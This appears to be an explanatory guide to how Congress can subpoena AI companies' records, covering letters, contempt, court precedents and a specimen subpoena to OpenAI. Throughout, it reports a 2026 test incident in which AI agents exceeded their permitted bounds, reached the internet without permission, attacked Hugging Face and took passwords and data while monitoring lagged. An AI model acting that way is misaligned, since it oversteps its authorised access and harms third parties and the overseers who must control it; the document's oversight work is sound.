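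| Deposition | Private testimony under oath | The chair, after notice to the ranking member, when the House has authorized depositions for that Congress | Committees with authority from their own rules or a Senate resolution |
| Public hearing | Public testimony, often under oath | The chair, normally with a week's notice | The same |

No rule requires a committee to follow this order. Most committees start with a letter because it is quick, and because a record of reasonable requests helps if they later need a chamber or a judge to enforce a subpoena. At each step, the chair has to decide whether the company is still supplying useful information or just stalling.

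A committee should send an early demand that the company preserve its records. This does not compel the company to hand them over, but obstructing a committee's investigation is a crime, and a company that deletes records after receiving the demand will struggle to claim that it did not know about the inquiry. The demand should name the message apps that staff use, since many can delete messages automatically. In March 2026 the House Judiciary Committee (2026) wrote to the custodian of records at TikTok, which was already under subpoena, about preserving material.

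Staff can use a company briefing to learn the names of teams, databases and internal reports, and then put those names in a subpoena. But without a transcript, they may be unable to prove later what the company told them. On 31 July, a Republican subcommittee chairman, Andy Ogles, and his Democratic counterpart, Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing about the Hugging Face attack, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

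A transcribed interview fixes that problem and gives staff hours for questions, whereas members at a hearing usually get five minutes each. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to one with three House committees for 1 December, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). If a witness refuses to answer, the committee can issue a subpoena. The House Judiciary Committee (2025) did so with Thomas Windom, a former federal prosecutor. It asked for his testimony in April 2025, he refused to give some of it, citing a Justice Department letter, and the committee wrote to him about a subpoena in July.

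In a House deposition, lawyers for the majority and minority parties take turns questioning the witness for up to an hour at a time. Witnesses can bring their own lawyers, but lawyers for anyone else may not attend. An employee who wants to speak freely should therefore hire a lawyer who does not also represent the company. The committee should get the documents before any deposition or hearing, so that it can show a witness an email instead of asking whether one exists.

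A committee can also subpoena testing vendors, embedded assessors and former employees directly. Those who want to cooperate may have signed confidentiality agreements that prevent them from volunteering information, and a subpoena gives them a much stronger reason to provide it.

Minority members cannot issue a subpoena, but those who sit on a committee can sometimes force a vote on one, an option they underuse. In July 2025, Democrats on a House Oversight subcommittee moved to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and won eight to two because three Republicans joined them. A similar motion on AI would need votes from a few majority members already worried about the technology.

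### What the August 2026 letters achieved

On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui sent OpenAI 23 questions about the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reports that 22 members wrote separately to Anthropic. The members wanted answers by 24 August and asked both companies to publish their logs.

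The members asked good questions in the letter released by Rep. Casar's office (2026). They asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, on what date and by whom. They also asked how often in the past year a model in internal use had exceeded its permitted bounds, and how many of those events the company had reported to anyone. Finally, they requested the exact task and scoring rules OpenAI had given the models.

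But the signatories were in the minority and wrote as individual members. As The Next Web pointed out, they could not call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. On the same day, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) had to ask the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange hearings where AI chief executives would testify under oath.

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline and OpenAI a week later, but neither released its logs. OpenAI mostly referred the members to already public material, including a conference talk, its own report and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. It also told them it was building automatic shutdown systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), but it had already announced that work. For now, staff pause a model's activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes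 that an alert is false.

Casar (2026) wrote in his follow-up letter to OpenAI that the company had not stated how it classified the models, how often its models had reached the internet without permission, what happened to the passwords and data they took, or whether it had told law enforcement. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar complained that Anthropic had not explained which models and dates its July review of test runs covered, or how close a Claude model had come to obtaining real money. This is Casar's own assessment, and some of his complaints are weak. For example, he faulted both companies for not promising guardrails that would guarantee no repeat, which no company could honestly promise. But most of the gaps concern facts that the companies could have looked up.

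The replies can still help an investigator decide what to request. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing them, so a committee can ask about those months. Anthropic mentioned follow-up experiments but gave few results, so more results should exist for a committee to request.

Rep. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September in letters to OpenAI and Anthropic (Rep. Casar's office, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). No fuller reply from either company appears to have become public by early December.

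One omission shows why a letter is not enough. The August letter asked whether anyone had warned OpenAI that it was at risk of such an incident. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a further letter, sent on 29 October, in which 20 House Democrats cited a New York Times report that two employees had given such a warning. The employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring tests of its newest models, and the executives had answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI's August reply did not mention the warnings.

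OpenAI had no legal duty to mention them. Even a false answer might not have been a crime, because the main federal law against lying to Congress covers investigations under a committee's authority, and these members were not acting for a committee. If a committee had subpoenaed the employees' messages, OpenAI would have had to produce them or openly refuse.

The October letter also concerned three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired after finding that they used disappearing messages in Signal chats with an outside researcher. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, but they deny sharing anything confidential. A committee could settle much of this disagreement by taking testimony from both sides, but it should demand any surviving messages soon.

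Senators also wrote to OpenAI in September. In a letter, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited reporting that OpenAI had allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine only one week of the incident (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). Casar had instead described the limit as six days of supervised access to records from 26 June to 13 July. The access agreement should show which description is correct.

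Josh Hawley, a Republican, was in a stronger position because he chaired a subcommittee. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he opened an investigation, asked OpenAI 16 questions and requested a wide range of internal documents by 1 October. He called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and objected that it had redacted important details from its report. His letter was still a request, and no answer appears to be public.

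### What the House Judiciary Committee has subpoenaed

Congress has already subpoenaed some AI companies, but the subpoenas concerned speech. On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, to ask whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* called these letters subpoenas, apparently by mistake. The committee's own index labels its demands of 26 February and 6 March as subpoenas but not those of 13 March, which the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* also calls letters. The difference matters because the 16 companies could lawfully have ignored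 a letter.

In February 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed eight technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, for their communications with foreign governments about what it considered censorship (*Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship*, 2025). On 5 November 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, subpoenaed OpenAI. The subpoena covers the company's communications with foreign governments about content moderation, according to MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports that Jordan was concerned about rules on disinformation and harmful content in places such as the European Union, Britain and Brazil, which he argued could limit what Americans can say online.

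By March 2026 the companies had together handed over thousands of internal documents and communications with European officials in response to these subpoenas, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). The committee gives no separate figure for OpenAI. That month it wrote to ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, after reading that European officials were switching to self-deleting messages. It reminded the companies that its subpoenas were "continuing in nature", so they had to keep producing new documents as they created them. The committee also argues that the subpoenas help the companies by letting them disclose documents without interference from foreign governments.

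None of this revealed much about model safety because the committee had not asked about it. Jordan's stated purpose was to protect Americans' speech, and the logs of a cyberattack test would not have been pertinent to that. The majority chose the subject, and a committee with another purpose could use the same power to ask for safety records. The companies' response to Jordan suggests that it would get at least some of them.

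### The change of control on 3 January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and take control when the new Congress convenes on 3 January. The law firm Morrison Foerster's advice to companies, *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), notes that the incoming chairs can send letters and preservation demands immediately. They cannot issue subpoenas until their committees have organized and adopted rules, probably in late January or February.

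House subpoenas expire at the end of each Congress. Jordan's demands will therefore lapse on 3 January, although he described them as continuing, and companies will not have to comply unless the new majority reissues them. The Senate is a continuing body, so its subpoenas generally survive, but Hawley will lose his chairmanship. Any new chair who wants to continue his investigation should ask for his correspondence with OpenAI.

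The incoming chairs have promised many subpoenas but said little about frontier AI companies. On election night, Robert Garcia, who expects to lead House Oversight, issued the statement "Lawyer up." Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wrote "Subpoenas." NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) puts the Epstein files and public corruption first among the priorities. The most specific threats to a technology company in late November concerned Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies use. Responding to Jensen Huang's reinstatement as Nvidia's chief executive during a dispute over export controls, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department.

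Morrison Foerster expects several committees to hold hearings with AI leaders, partly because comprehensive legislation is unlikely. President Trump's response to the election was "VETO". The prospect of a veto should not invalidate a subpoena, though a company might argue that it leaves the committee without a real legislative purpose. The legal question is whether Congress could legislate on the subject, and *McGrain* did not require even a draft bill. A shortage of staff is a more serious obstacle, because the same investigators will also be needed for work on Iran, corruption and the cost of living. A member who wants an AI subpoena in February should therefore give the chair a finished draft in December.

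### A specimen subpoena schedule

A subpoena's schedule lists what the recipient must produce. This schedule is for OpenAI and would suit the House Oversight Committee. Staff should fill in the missing names after a briefing.

> OpenAI must produce the documents below by [date]. "OpenAI" includes its subsidiaries, and "document" means any record that OpenAI holds or has the right to obtain, including drafts, logs, chat messages, and work messages on personal devices. "The models" means every version of GPT-5.6 Sol and of the internal research model involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. "Unauthorized action" means any use of a network, account, password or system that the test's written rules did not permit. Unless an item gives another start date, this subpoena covers 1 January 2026 to the date of this subpoena. Search shared drives, incident trackers, evaluation databases, and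 the files of Sam Altman; [name], head of security; [name], who ran the ExploitGym evaluation; [name], chair of the Safety Advisory Group; [name], head of data acquisition; and [name], head of government sales. **Item 1** (training data, from 1 January 2021) requires documents sufficient to show the name, source, licence and dates of acquisition, first use and deletion of each dataset obtained for possible use in training the models, and all messages about whether to use a source that staff believed to be unauthorized. **Item 2** (risk evaluations) requires the plan, model version, safeguards, number of runs, results and threshold for concern for each cybersecurity evaluation of the models, finished or not; complete logs of every run with an unauthorized action; and all messages sent before 16 July 2026 that raised concerns about monitoring. **Item 3** (release decisions) requires the reports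 on GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities and safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, any dissent, and the final decision; the approval for internal use of the research model; and all communications with federal officials about when, or to whom, OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 Sol. **Item 4** (government contracts, from 1 June 2025) requires every version of agreements HQ0883-25-9-0012 and HB00012690001 and of the February 2026 agreement for classified work, with all modifications, task orders, usage policies and side letters. Produce emails and messages as searchable files that keep the sender, recipients, date and attachments; chats as whole conversations; and logs and spreadsheets in their original format. Number every page and state which item it answers. For anything withheld or redacted, list the date, author, recipients, type of document, item number and specific reason. If a document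 no longer exists, state when and why it was destroyed. Do not send model weights, customers' conversations or instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw; log any such material and contact the committee about inspecting it. Deliver classified documents only through the committee's security office.

Casar's follow-up letter dates the agents' first unauthorized access to the internet to 26 May, so a request for records from July onward would miss it. A request for records from January onward would include it and should also cover the employees' warnings. Requests about training data need to cover a longer period because the company may have collected the data years before it built the models.

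The phrase "documents sufficient to show" limits the company's burden. OpenAI, for example, could produce one reliable record of a dataset's licence instead of searching for every email that mentions it. A document subpoena generally covers only records that already exist. A committee can ask for a new inventory by letter, but if it uses a subpoena, it should demand the records its staff would need to compile one, or question a witness who knows the answers.

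Companies have reason to worry about a schedule like this. Morrison Foerster advises them to assume that anything they give Congress will become public, because committees control their own records and can publish them. The exclusions protect the most dangerous material, and a committee can offer further protection for trade secrets. For example, when Sen. Hawley demanded documents about AI chatbots and children in 2025, he invited companies to discuss a confidentiality agreement with his staff, according to the letter quoted in his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*.

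### Poor requests and better ones

Jordan's March 2025 letters show how a request can become too broad. Engadget quotes a demand for documents, covering five years, "referring or relating to" the moderation or restriction of the "content, input, or output" of an AI model. The committee limited this to discussions with the Biden administration and related conversations, but companies still had to decide which of their many conversations about filters were related. The August 2026 questions had a different weakness, since many called for descriptions of events but not for the records.

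| Poor request | What goes wrong | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| Provide all documents relating to AI safety. | It covers much of the company's work, so the company will object to the burden or choose what to send. | Provide the plan and results of each cybersecurity evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol since 1 January 2026, including unfinished ones. |
| Did anyone warn you about this risk? | The company can answer vaguely or leave the warning out. | Provide all messages to executives before 16 July 2026 that raised concerns about the monitoring of tests. |
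| How often have your models exceeded their permitted bounds? | The company decides what counts. | Provide the incident tracker's entry for every unauthorized action, as defined above. |
| Do you commit to preventing another incident? | It produces a promise. | Provide each change to test security approved since 16 July 2026, with its date and the person responsible. |

A narrow request can miss a document that nobody outside the company knew to ask for. A committee can reduce that risk by making broad requests for a few people's documents and narrow requests for everyone else's. For example, it might demand every message about the Hugging Face attack from five named executives but only the final test reports from the rest of the company. If OpenAI objects that a search would return too much, committee staff can ask how many documents each search term finds in each person's files, then narrow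 the terms that return the most irrelevant material.

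## When a company refuses: objections, contempt and compromise

An AI company that receives a subpoena will probably produce some records, object to other requests and offer to negotiate. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) observes that the vast majority of congressional investigations end in negotiation. The terms depend on which objections a court would accept and how long it would take the committee to get a ruling.

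Refusing an entire subpoena is a poor strategy. Peter Navarro, a former White House adviser, gave no documents or testimony to the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. He claimed executive privilege, which protects a president's confidential communications, before he had seen the subpoena. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld his conviction for contempt of Congress. Judge Patricia Millett held in *United States v. Navarro* (2026) that only a president or someone the president authorizes can claim that privilege. She added that Navarro had also withheld material the privilege could not have covered, such as records about his own published book. DLA Piper's *Congressional subpoenas* (2026) applies the lesson to companies, which normally have to make trade secret or privacy objections one request and one document at a time.

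### Trade secrets

No federal law exempts trade secrets from a congressional subpoena. Trade secret law lets an owner sue someone who takes or reveals a secret improperly, and obeying a lawful order is not improper. Even in ordinary lawsuits, courts have never treated trade secrets as absolutely privileged. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), Ashland tried to stop the FTC from giving a House subcommittee the company's confidential data on natural gas reserves. The courts refused to block the transfer because they presume that committees will handle such material responsibly.

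Almost everything an AI company knows about its models is commercially confidential, so exempting such information would put most of the industry beyond Congress's reach. The company's best reply is that publishing a secret would permanently destroy its value, and nobody would compensate the company for the loss.

That fear is realistic. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the other side to keep documents confidential, but no judge supervises a committee that way. Judge David Tatel (2017), in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer*, held that courts cannot order a committee to return, destroy or refrain from publishing documents it obtained for a legitimate legislative purpose. An earlier case applied the same protection to papers that a paralegal had stolen from a tobacco company's law firm. A company therefore mostly has to trust a chair who promises confidentiality, and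 a later chair might not keep that promise.

Baker McKenzie's *United States court reinforces duty to respond to congressional subpoenas* (2026) suggests that *Navarro* and *Mazars* give companies some support for resisting demands for confidential business information. That support is thin because, although both courts wrote that recipients keep their common law privileges, the examples in *Mazars* are legal advice and executive privilege, not trade secrets. Usually, the company produces the documents, marks the sensitive passages, and gets a promise that the committee will consult it before publishing them.

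### Legal advice

A company has a better chance of withholding its lawyers' advice. In court, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to seek or give legal advice, but Congress maintains that a privilege created by judges cannot limit an investigative power that comes from the Constitution. King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege* (2026) cites an 1857 House vote against recognizing the privilege, and notes that no federal appeals court has settled the question. In 2023, a federal judge in New York read *Mazars* as letting a witness claim the privilege and letting the committee overrule that claim.

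A committee can argue that a company could use attorney-client privilege to hide a whole incident investigation by having lawyers run it. The company can answer that employees will not tell its lawyers the truth if Congress may read what they say. It also worries that people suing it will demand any material it gives a committee, arguing that sharing the material waived the privilege.

In practice, committees usually respect attorney-client privilege or find the facts elsewhere. During the Senate's Whitewater investigation in the 1990s, the Clintons produced notes of a meeting with lawyers only after the committee agreed that this would not waive the privilege. An AI company's test logs and incident tracker are easier to get because the privilege covers legal advice, not the underlying facts, and emailing a log to a lawyer does not make it privileged.

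### Classified information

Classified information belongs to the government, and a company cannot lawfully give it to people without clearance. A committee with cleared staff and secure storage can therefore overcome most of the company's objection. The executive branch may still object that disclosure could expose intelligence sources or military plans. The committee can respond that Congress funds these programs and cannot judge them without knowing what they are.

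In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for records of the FBI's requests for warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The D.C. Circuit pressed both sides to negotiate and in 1977 set out a compromise in which the subcommittee would receive edited records and check them against a sample of the originals. A committee that subpoenaed OpenAI for its Pentagon agreement on classified work could face a similar lawsuit, even if OpenAI were willing to comply.

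### Users' private conversations

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents of those messages. Its exceptions include the user's consent but not a congressional subpoena. It is unclear whether the Act covers every conversation with a chatbot, and a committee could argue that Congress did not mean to restrict its own investigations. But disclosure would still expose users who are not under investigation, many of whom have told a chatbot things they would tell nobody else.

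A committee studying harm to children might still need to see real conversations. It can ask for a sample with identifying details removed, as the court did in the New York Times case against OpenAI, or find users who consent to share theirs. Test transcripts rarely raise the same privacy problem, because most contain no customer's words. A company can remove any stolen passwords and outsiders' personal data and produce the rest.

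### Agreements with customers and assessors

A private contract cannot override a legal duty to obey a subpoena, and most confidentiality agreements allow disclosures that the law requires. Under the House Oversight Committee's standard instructions, a company may not use such an agreement as a reason to withhold documents.

When a Senate committee subpoenaed Ralph de la Torre, the chief executive of the hospital chain Steward Health Care, he replied that Steward had "denied authorization" for him to speak on its behalf and that a bankruptcy court order barred him from revealing certain information. The committee answered that neither reason excused him from appearing (*de la Torre v. Cassidy*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The second reason was stronger, because violating a court order can itself be contempt. A company under such an order should ask the judge to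 change it.

AI companies can argue that assessors and customers shared information because they were promised confidentiality, and that they may share less if Congress overrides that promise. But if that argument succeeded, any two companies could hide a subject from Congress by signing a confidentiality agreement. Normally the company notifies the other party, gives it a few days to object to the committee, and then produces the documents.

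### Free speech

The First Amendment limits congressional investigations, and a technology company has tested how far it protects internal records. Backpage, a classified advertising website, refused to comply with a Senate subcommittee's subpoena about how it screened its "adult" section for sex trafficking. Its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, argued that the demand intruded on editorial judgment. His lawyers, Ross, Brand and Corn-Revere (2016), in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Application*, called the subcommittee's goal "more prosecutorial than legislative".

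In *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer*, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the objection. She found that merely searching for documents does not restrict anyone's speech, and that Ferrer had not explained how producing any particular document would. The subcommittee had also told Backpage to redact information about its users, so any effect on speech was slight. Still, the objection was more than a pretext, since two groups that defend civil liberties online, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, supported Ferrer on appeal.

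Free speech is a weak reason for an AI company to withhold the logs of a cyberattack. The company would have a stronger case if a committee demanded to know why its model answers political questions as it does, or singled the company out for criticizing the government. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on a claim of that kind against the executive branch. But the Speech or Debate Clause would probably block a similar suit against a committee, so the company would have to refuse the demand and raise the free-speech objection in its defence.

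### Excessive breadth

The recipient has to show that a subpoena is unreasonably broad or burdensome. Ferrer never estimated how many documents the disputed requests covered, although Backpage had offered to prepare millions of pages in response to another request. Backpage also said it had no written policy on its current screening, so it would have to review hundreds of employees' emails. Collyer did not excuse it from that work, writing "So be it." An AI company that released a model without recording its reasons could also have to search its employees' emails for them.

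A company with a good objection will estimate how long its lawyers would need to read everything the subpoena covers. The two sides usually end these disputes by agreeing on a list of people, dates and search terms.

### Four ways to enforce a subpoena

**Criminal contempt** punishes a refusal. The committee first votes to report the refusal to the full House or Senate. If the chamber approves, its presiding officer sends the case to the US attorney for the District of Columbia, who can take it to a grand jury. The statute directs the US attorney to do so, but the Justice Department has long maintained that prosecutors can decline. A conviction carries between one and twelve months in jail and a fine of up to $100,000, but it may not produce any information. Navarro and Steve Bannon, another Trump adviser who defied the January 6 committee, each served four months, according to Roll Call's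 *US moves to wipe out Stephen Bannon contempt of Congress case* (2026), and neither ever testified to the committee.

The Senate's civil enforcement statute is better suited to getting documents. The committee sends the Senate a resolution, the full Senate votes on it, and the Senate Legal Counsel asks the federal court in Washington to enforce the subpoena. The judge can order compliance or decline to, but cannot rewrite the subpoena. If the recipient defies the order, the judge can impose fines or jail until the recipient complies. The statute covers companies and their executives, but not federal officials who withhold information on the executive branch's behalf.

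**House civil suits** have a weaker legal basis because the House has no such statute. It can authorize its lawyers to sue, but the subpoena's recipient may argue that no law gives the House the right to do so. The D.C. Circuit considered this argument in a dispute over testimony by Don McGahn, President Trump's former White House counsel. In August 2020 the full court held that the House had suffered an injury that could justify a lawsuit. Later that month a three-judge panel dismissed the case because no statute authorized it. The full court set aside the panel's decision, and the parties settled before it ruled again. McGahn testified in June 2021, more than two years after the subpoena.

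**Inherent contempt** is the power of the House or Senate to arrest and detain someone who defies it. The chamber would send its sergeant-at-arms to bring the person in, hold a hearing, and vote on whether to detain them. Neither chamber has detained anyone this way since 1935, when the Senate jailed the aviation lawyer William MacCracken for ten days over papers removed from his office. The power still exists "subject to practical limitations", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (2014). Congress has no working jail and little time for trials, and the arrest of a well-known chief executive would probably draw more attention than the missing records. Some members have proposed fines instead, but in July 2024 the House voted 210 to 204 against fining Attorney General Merrick Garland $10,000 a day.

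### How the odds change in 2027

The new Democratic majorities will have to send criminal contempt cases to President Trump's Justice Department until January 2029. In August 2025 the department asked the D.C. Circuit to strike the brief it had filed against Navarro under President Biden. In February 2026 it moved to dismiss Bannon's case, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Moves to Void Bannon’s Contempt of Congress Conviction* (2026). Both men had defied a committee investigating Trump. The department is therefore unlikely to prosecute an AI executive who refuses to hand over records of talks with the White House.

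The White House could also give a company a reason to refuse. Baker McKenzie points to a memorandum of 10 August 2026 in which the Justice Department argues that the president can claim executive privilege over some communications with private advisers. If the president made that claim about talks with OpenAI over the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI could cite it, and the department would have to reject its own reasoning to prosecute the company for contempt.

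It is harder to predict how the administration would respond if a company refused to hand over test logs or training data. The administration has fought Anthropic in court, and its FTC is investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might welcome a case against either. But prosecutors could then pursue a company that had angered the president and ignore another that had refused the same request.

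An executive who refuses could still be prosecuted after the 2028 election. The usual time limit for prosecuting federal crimes is five years, so a new administration could prosecute a March 2027 refusal until March 2032. A pardon from Trump would remove that risk.

Civil enforcement doesn't depend on the Justice Department, but opponents in the Senate can filibuster the resolution, so supporters may need 60 votes. Morrison Foerster expected Democrats to hold at least 54 seats, leaving them up to six votes short. Some Republicans might join them on AI safety, since Hawley opened his own investigation of OpenAI. In the House, Democrats can easily win the vote but would have to sue without a statute that clearly authorizes it. A Senate subcommittee should therefore subpoena the records the company is likely to fight hardest to withhold, even if a House committee leads the rest of the investigation.

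### Backpage, from subpoena to published report

The Backpage case is the closest precedent for seeking an AI company's internal records. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wanted to compare Backpage's claims about screening ads with what its staff did, much as a committee might compare a system card with test logs.

| Date | What happened | Months since first subpoena |
|---|---|---|
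| 15 April 2015 | The subcommittee asked Backpage for an interview | – |
| 7 July 2015 | It subpoenaed 41 categories of documents | 0 |
| 1 October 2015 | It withdrew that subpoena and sent Ferrer a new one with eight categories | 3 |
| 3 November 2015 | It overruled his objections | 4 |
| 19 November 2015 | Ferrer failed to appear at a hearing | 4 |
| 17 March 2016 | The Senate voted 96–0 to enforce three of the eight requests | 8 |
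| 29 March 2016 | The subcommittee went to court | 9 |
| 5 August 2016 | Collyer ordered Ferrer to comply within ten days | 13 |
| 13 September 2016 | The Supreme Court refused to delay the order, and Ferrer produced about 110,000 pages | 14 |
| Late November 2016 | He produced the remaining documents that he did not claim were privileged | 17 |
| 10 January 2017 | The subcommittee held its last hearing and published its report | 18 |
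| 16 May 2017 | The D.C. Circuit dismissed his appeal and vacated the 2016 orders | 22 |

The court order made a large difference. Before the lawsuit, Backpage had produced only 65 pages in response to the three requests, and 21 of those were already public. It had also sent more than 16,000 pages of its responses to police subpoenas, which the subcommittee did not need. Page counts are therefore a poor measure of whether a company is cooperating.

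Internal records cited in the published report showed that Backpage had posted ads after deleting words that suggested child prostitution. A committee relying only on the company's description of its "moderation" would have missed this.

Ferrer kept trying to delay. Bean (2020), in *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2016 District Court Opinions on Backpage Requests*, lists three rulings against him in seven weeks, although the judge allowed a short extension. He first raised attorney-client privilege in court on the day the Supreme Court turned him down. Collyer ruled that he had raised it too late, but the appeals court let him withhold those documents while he appealed. The subcommittee finished its investigation without them.

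The case has limits as a precedent. The D.C. Circuit vacated the 2016 orders (Inside Political Law, 2017), so they do not bind later judges. Few companies are as unpopular as Backpage, and the Senate may not vote 96–0 against an AI company that many senators hope will help the United States compete with China.

Tatel's opinion also gives companies a reason to resist for longer. Ferrer could not get a ruling on appeal, partly because he had handed over the documents and no court could order the subcommittee to give them back. Tatel explained that a recipient can preserve an objection by defying the court's order, accepting a finding of contempt, and appealing. An AI company might take that risk to protect its most valuable secrets.

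### Steward Health Care: a fast vote and no testimony

In the Steward case, the Senate acted much faster but learned less. Its health committee subpoenaed de la Torre on 25 July 2024, after the hospital chain's bankruptcy. He missed the hearing on 12 September. A week later the committee approved both civil enforcement and criminal contempt by 20 votes to 0, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *HELP Committee Votes to Hold Steward Health CEO in Contempt*. On 25 September the full Senate approved the criminal contempt resolution by unanimous consent. Washington Legal Foundation's *Senate Finds Corporate CEO In Contempt of Congress, Refers for Criminal Prosecution* (2024) notes that the Senate had not voted to hold anyone in criminal contempt since 1971.

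The Senate never voted on the civil resolution. De la Torre sued the committee on 30 September, claiming that it had violated his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. A year later the district court dismissed his suit and noted that no prosecution was pending. On 31 July 2026 the D.C. Circuit called his arguments "wholly meritless" in *de la Torre v. Cassidy* (Millett, 2026). A witness must appear and claim that right question by question (Arnold & Porter, *D.C. Circuit Reaffirms That Congressional Witnesses Must Appear to Invoke the Fifth*, 2026).

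Even if de la Torre had appeared, he might have refused to answer. A corporation, unlike an individual, has no Fifth Amendment privilege, which is another reason to get an AI company's records before its chief executive testifies. A committee that expects a refusal should ask the Senate to vote on civil enforcement and criminal contempt at the same time.

### Can a committee finish in one Congress?

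The Senate held de la Torre in contempt two months after the subpoena, but the appeals court took 24 months to rule, as long as an entire Congress. Backpage took 14 months to produce most of its documents, and the report took 18 months, coming out a week after the Congress had ended. The late report caused no legal problem in the Senate, but a House subpoena would already have expired.

On the Backpage timetable, a committee that issued a subpoena in mid-February 2027 would receive most of the documents in late April 2028 and report in mid-August. That would leave less than five months before the next Congress, with an election in between.

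AI companies release models much faster than that. OpenAI took 13 months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, about as long as the Senate needed to get a court order against Backpage, but ten weeks to go from the limited launch of GPT-5.6 to the release of GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, OpenAI would release about six more models in the 14 months before a committee received most of the documents. The committee could still learn from the records what the company knew and whether it told the truth, but too late to affect the release of the model they describe.

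A committee could go faster if it matched the two months the Senate took to vote against de la Torre and the five and a half months the Backpage case took from the court filing to the main production. It could then have most of the documents in about eight months, or by mid-October 2027. To do so, it would need to draft the enforcement resolution before the subpoena's deadline and avoid months of letters about objections it had already rejected.

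### Compromises for logs, inventories and contracts

A compromise can save most of that time if it lets the committee check the company's claims. The company can let staff read documents in a secure room without taking copies, deliver records in stages, redact some passages, or show classified material only to cleared staff.

**Model logs** suit a reading room because they can run to hundreds of millions of transcripts, far more than a committee could store or read, and some contain working methods of attack. Staff should be able to bring a technical expert, search the full set with their own terms, and draw a random sample to check against the cases the company has flagged. The company should not monitor their searches, because that would reveal what the committee suspects. Staff also need to take away redacted copies of important transcripts so that they can quote them at a hearing. Access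 should last for weeks, because the six days that Casar described for METR and Redwood Research would be too short for a committee starting from nothing.

**Data inventories** suit staged production. An inventory is small enough to copy, and committee staff may need to compare it with court filings for months, so a reading room would slow them down. The company could first deliver its existing lists, licences and deletion records, then messages about sources its employees believed to be unauthorized, and finally the less important datasets. The committee should set the order, because Backpage's early deliveries show that a company can send thousands of pages and leave out the important ones. The company can reasonably redact prices and the names of specialist datasets, but not the names of pirate sites.

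Cleared staff need to read the classified parts of **government contracts**, and the committee needs ordinary copies of everything else. The contracts are short and the company knows where they are, so it has little reason to ask to deliver them in stages. It can redact technical details and unit prices from the copies, provided staff can read the originals. The terms on surveillance, weapons and oversight should stay in the committee's copy, because staff will need to compare them with later amendments.

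The company should give a reason for each redaction in a record and let staff check a sample of the originals, as the D.C. Circuit proposed in the AT&T case. Staff using a reading room should also keep their own record of what they searched for and found, because the company controls the machines and could erase their search results, as OpenAI's engineers accidentally did to the New York Times.

The committee should put every compromise in writing, with a date on which it will seek enforcement if the company has not delivered. Offering to compromise can also help the committee in court. Collyer noted that the subcommittee had cut its demands from 41 categories to eight, gone to court over only three, and offered to agree on search terms, which made it hard for Ferrer to call the subpoena oppressive.

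## What state legislatures and other parliaments can compel

State legislatures and foreign parliaments can also demand records from AI companies. The California Legislature is the best placed to do so, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. Foreign parliaments can have very broad formal powers, but they have little ability to compel a person to testify or obtain a file in San Francisco.

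| Legislature | Who can issue an order | Reach beyond its territory | Sanction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The President of the Senate, the Speaker, or a committee chair with the Rules Committee's permission | Doubtful for witnesses who live elsewhere | Arrest, detention or a misdemeanour charge | Enron, 2001–02 |
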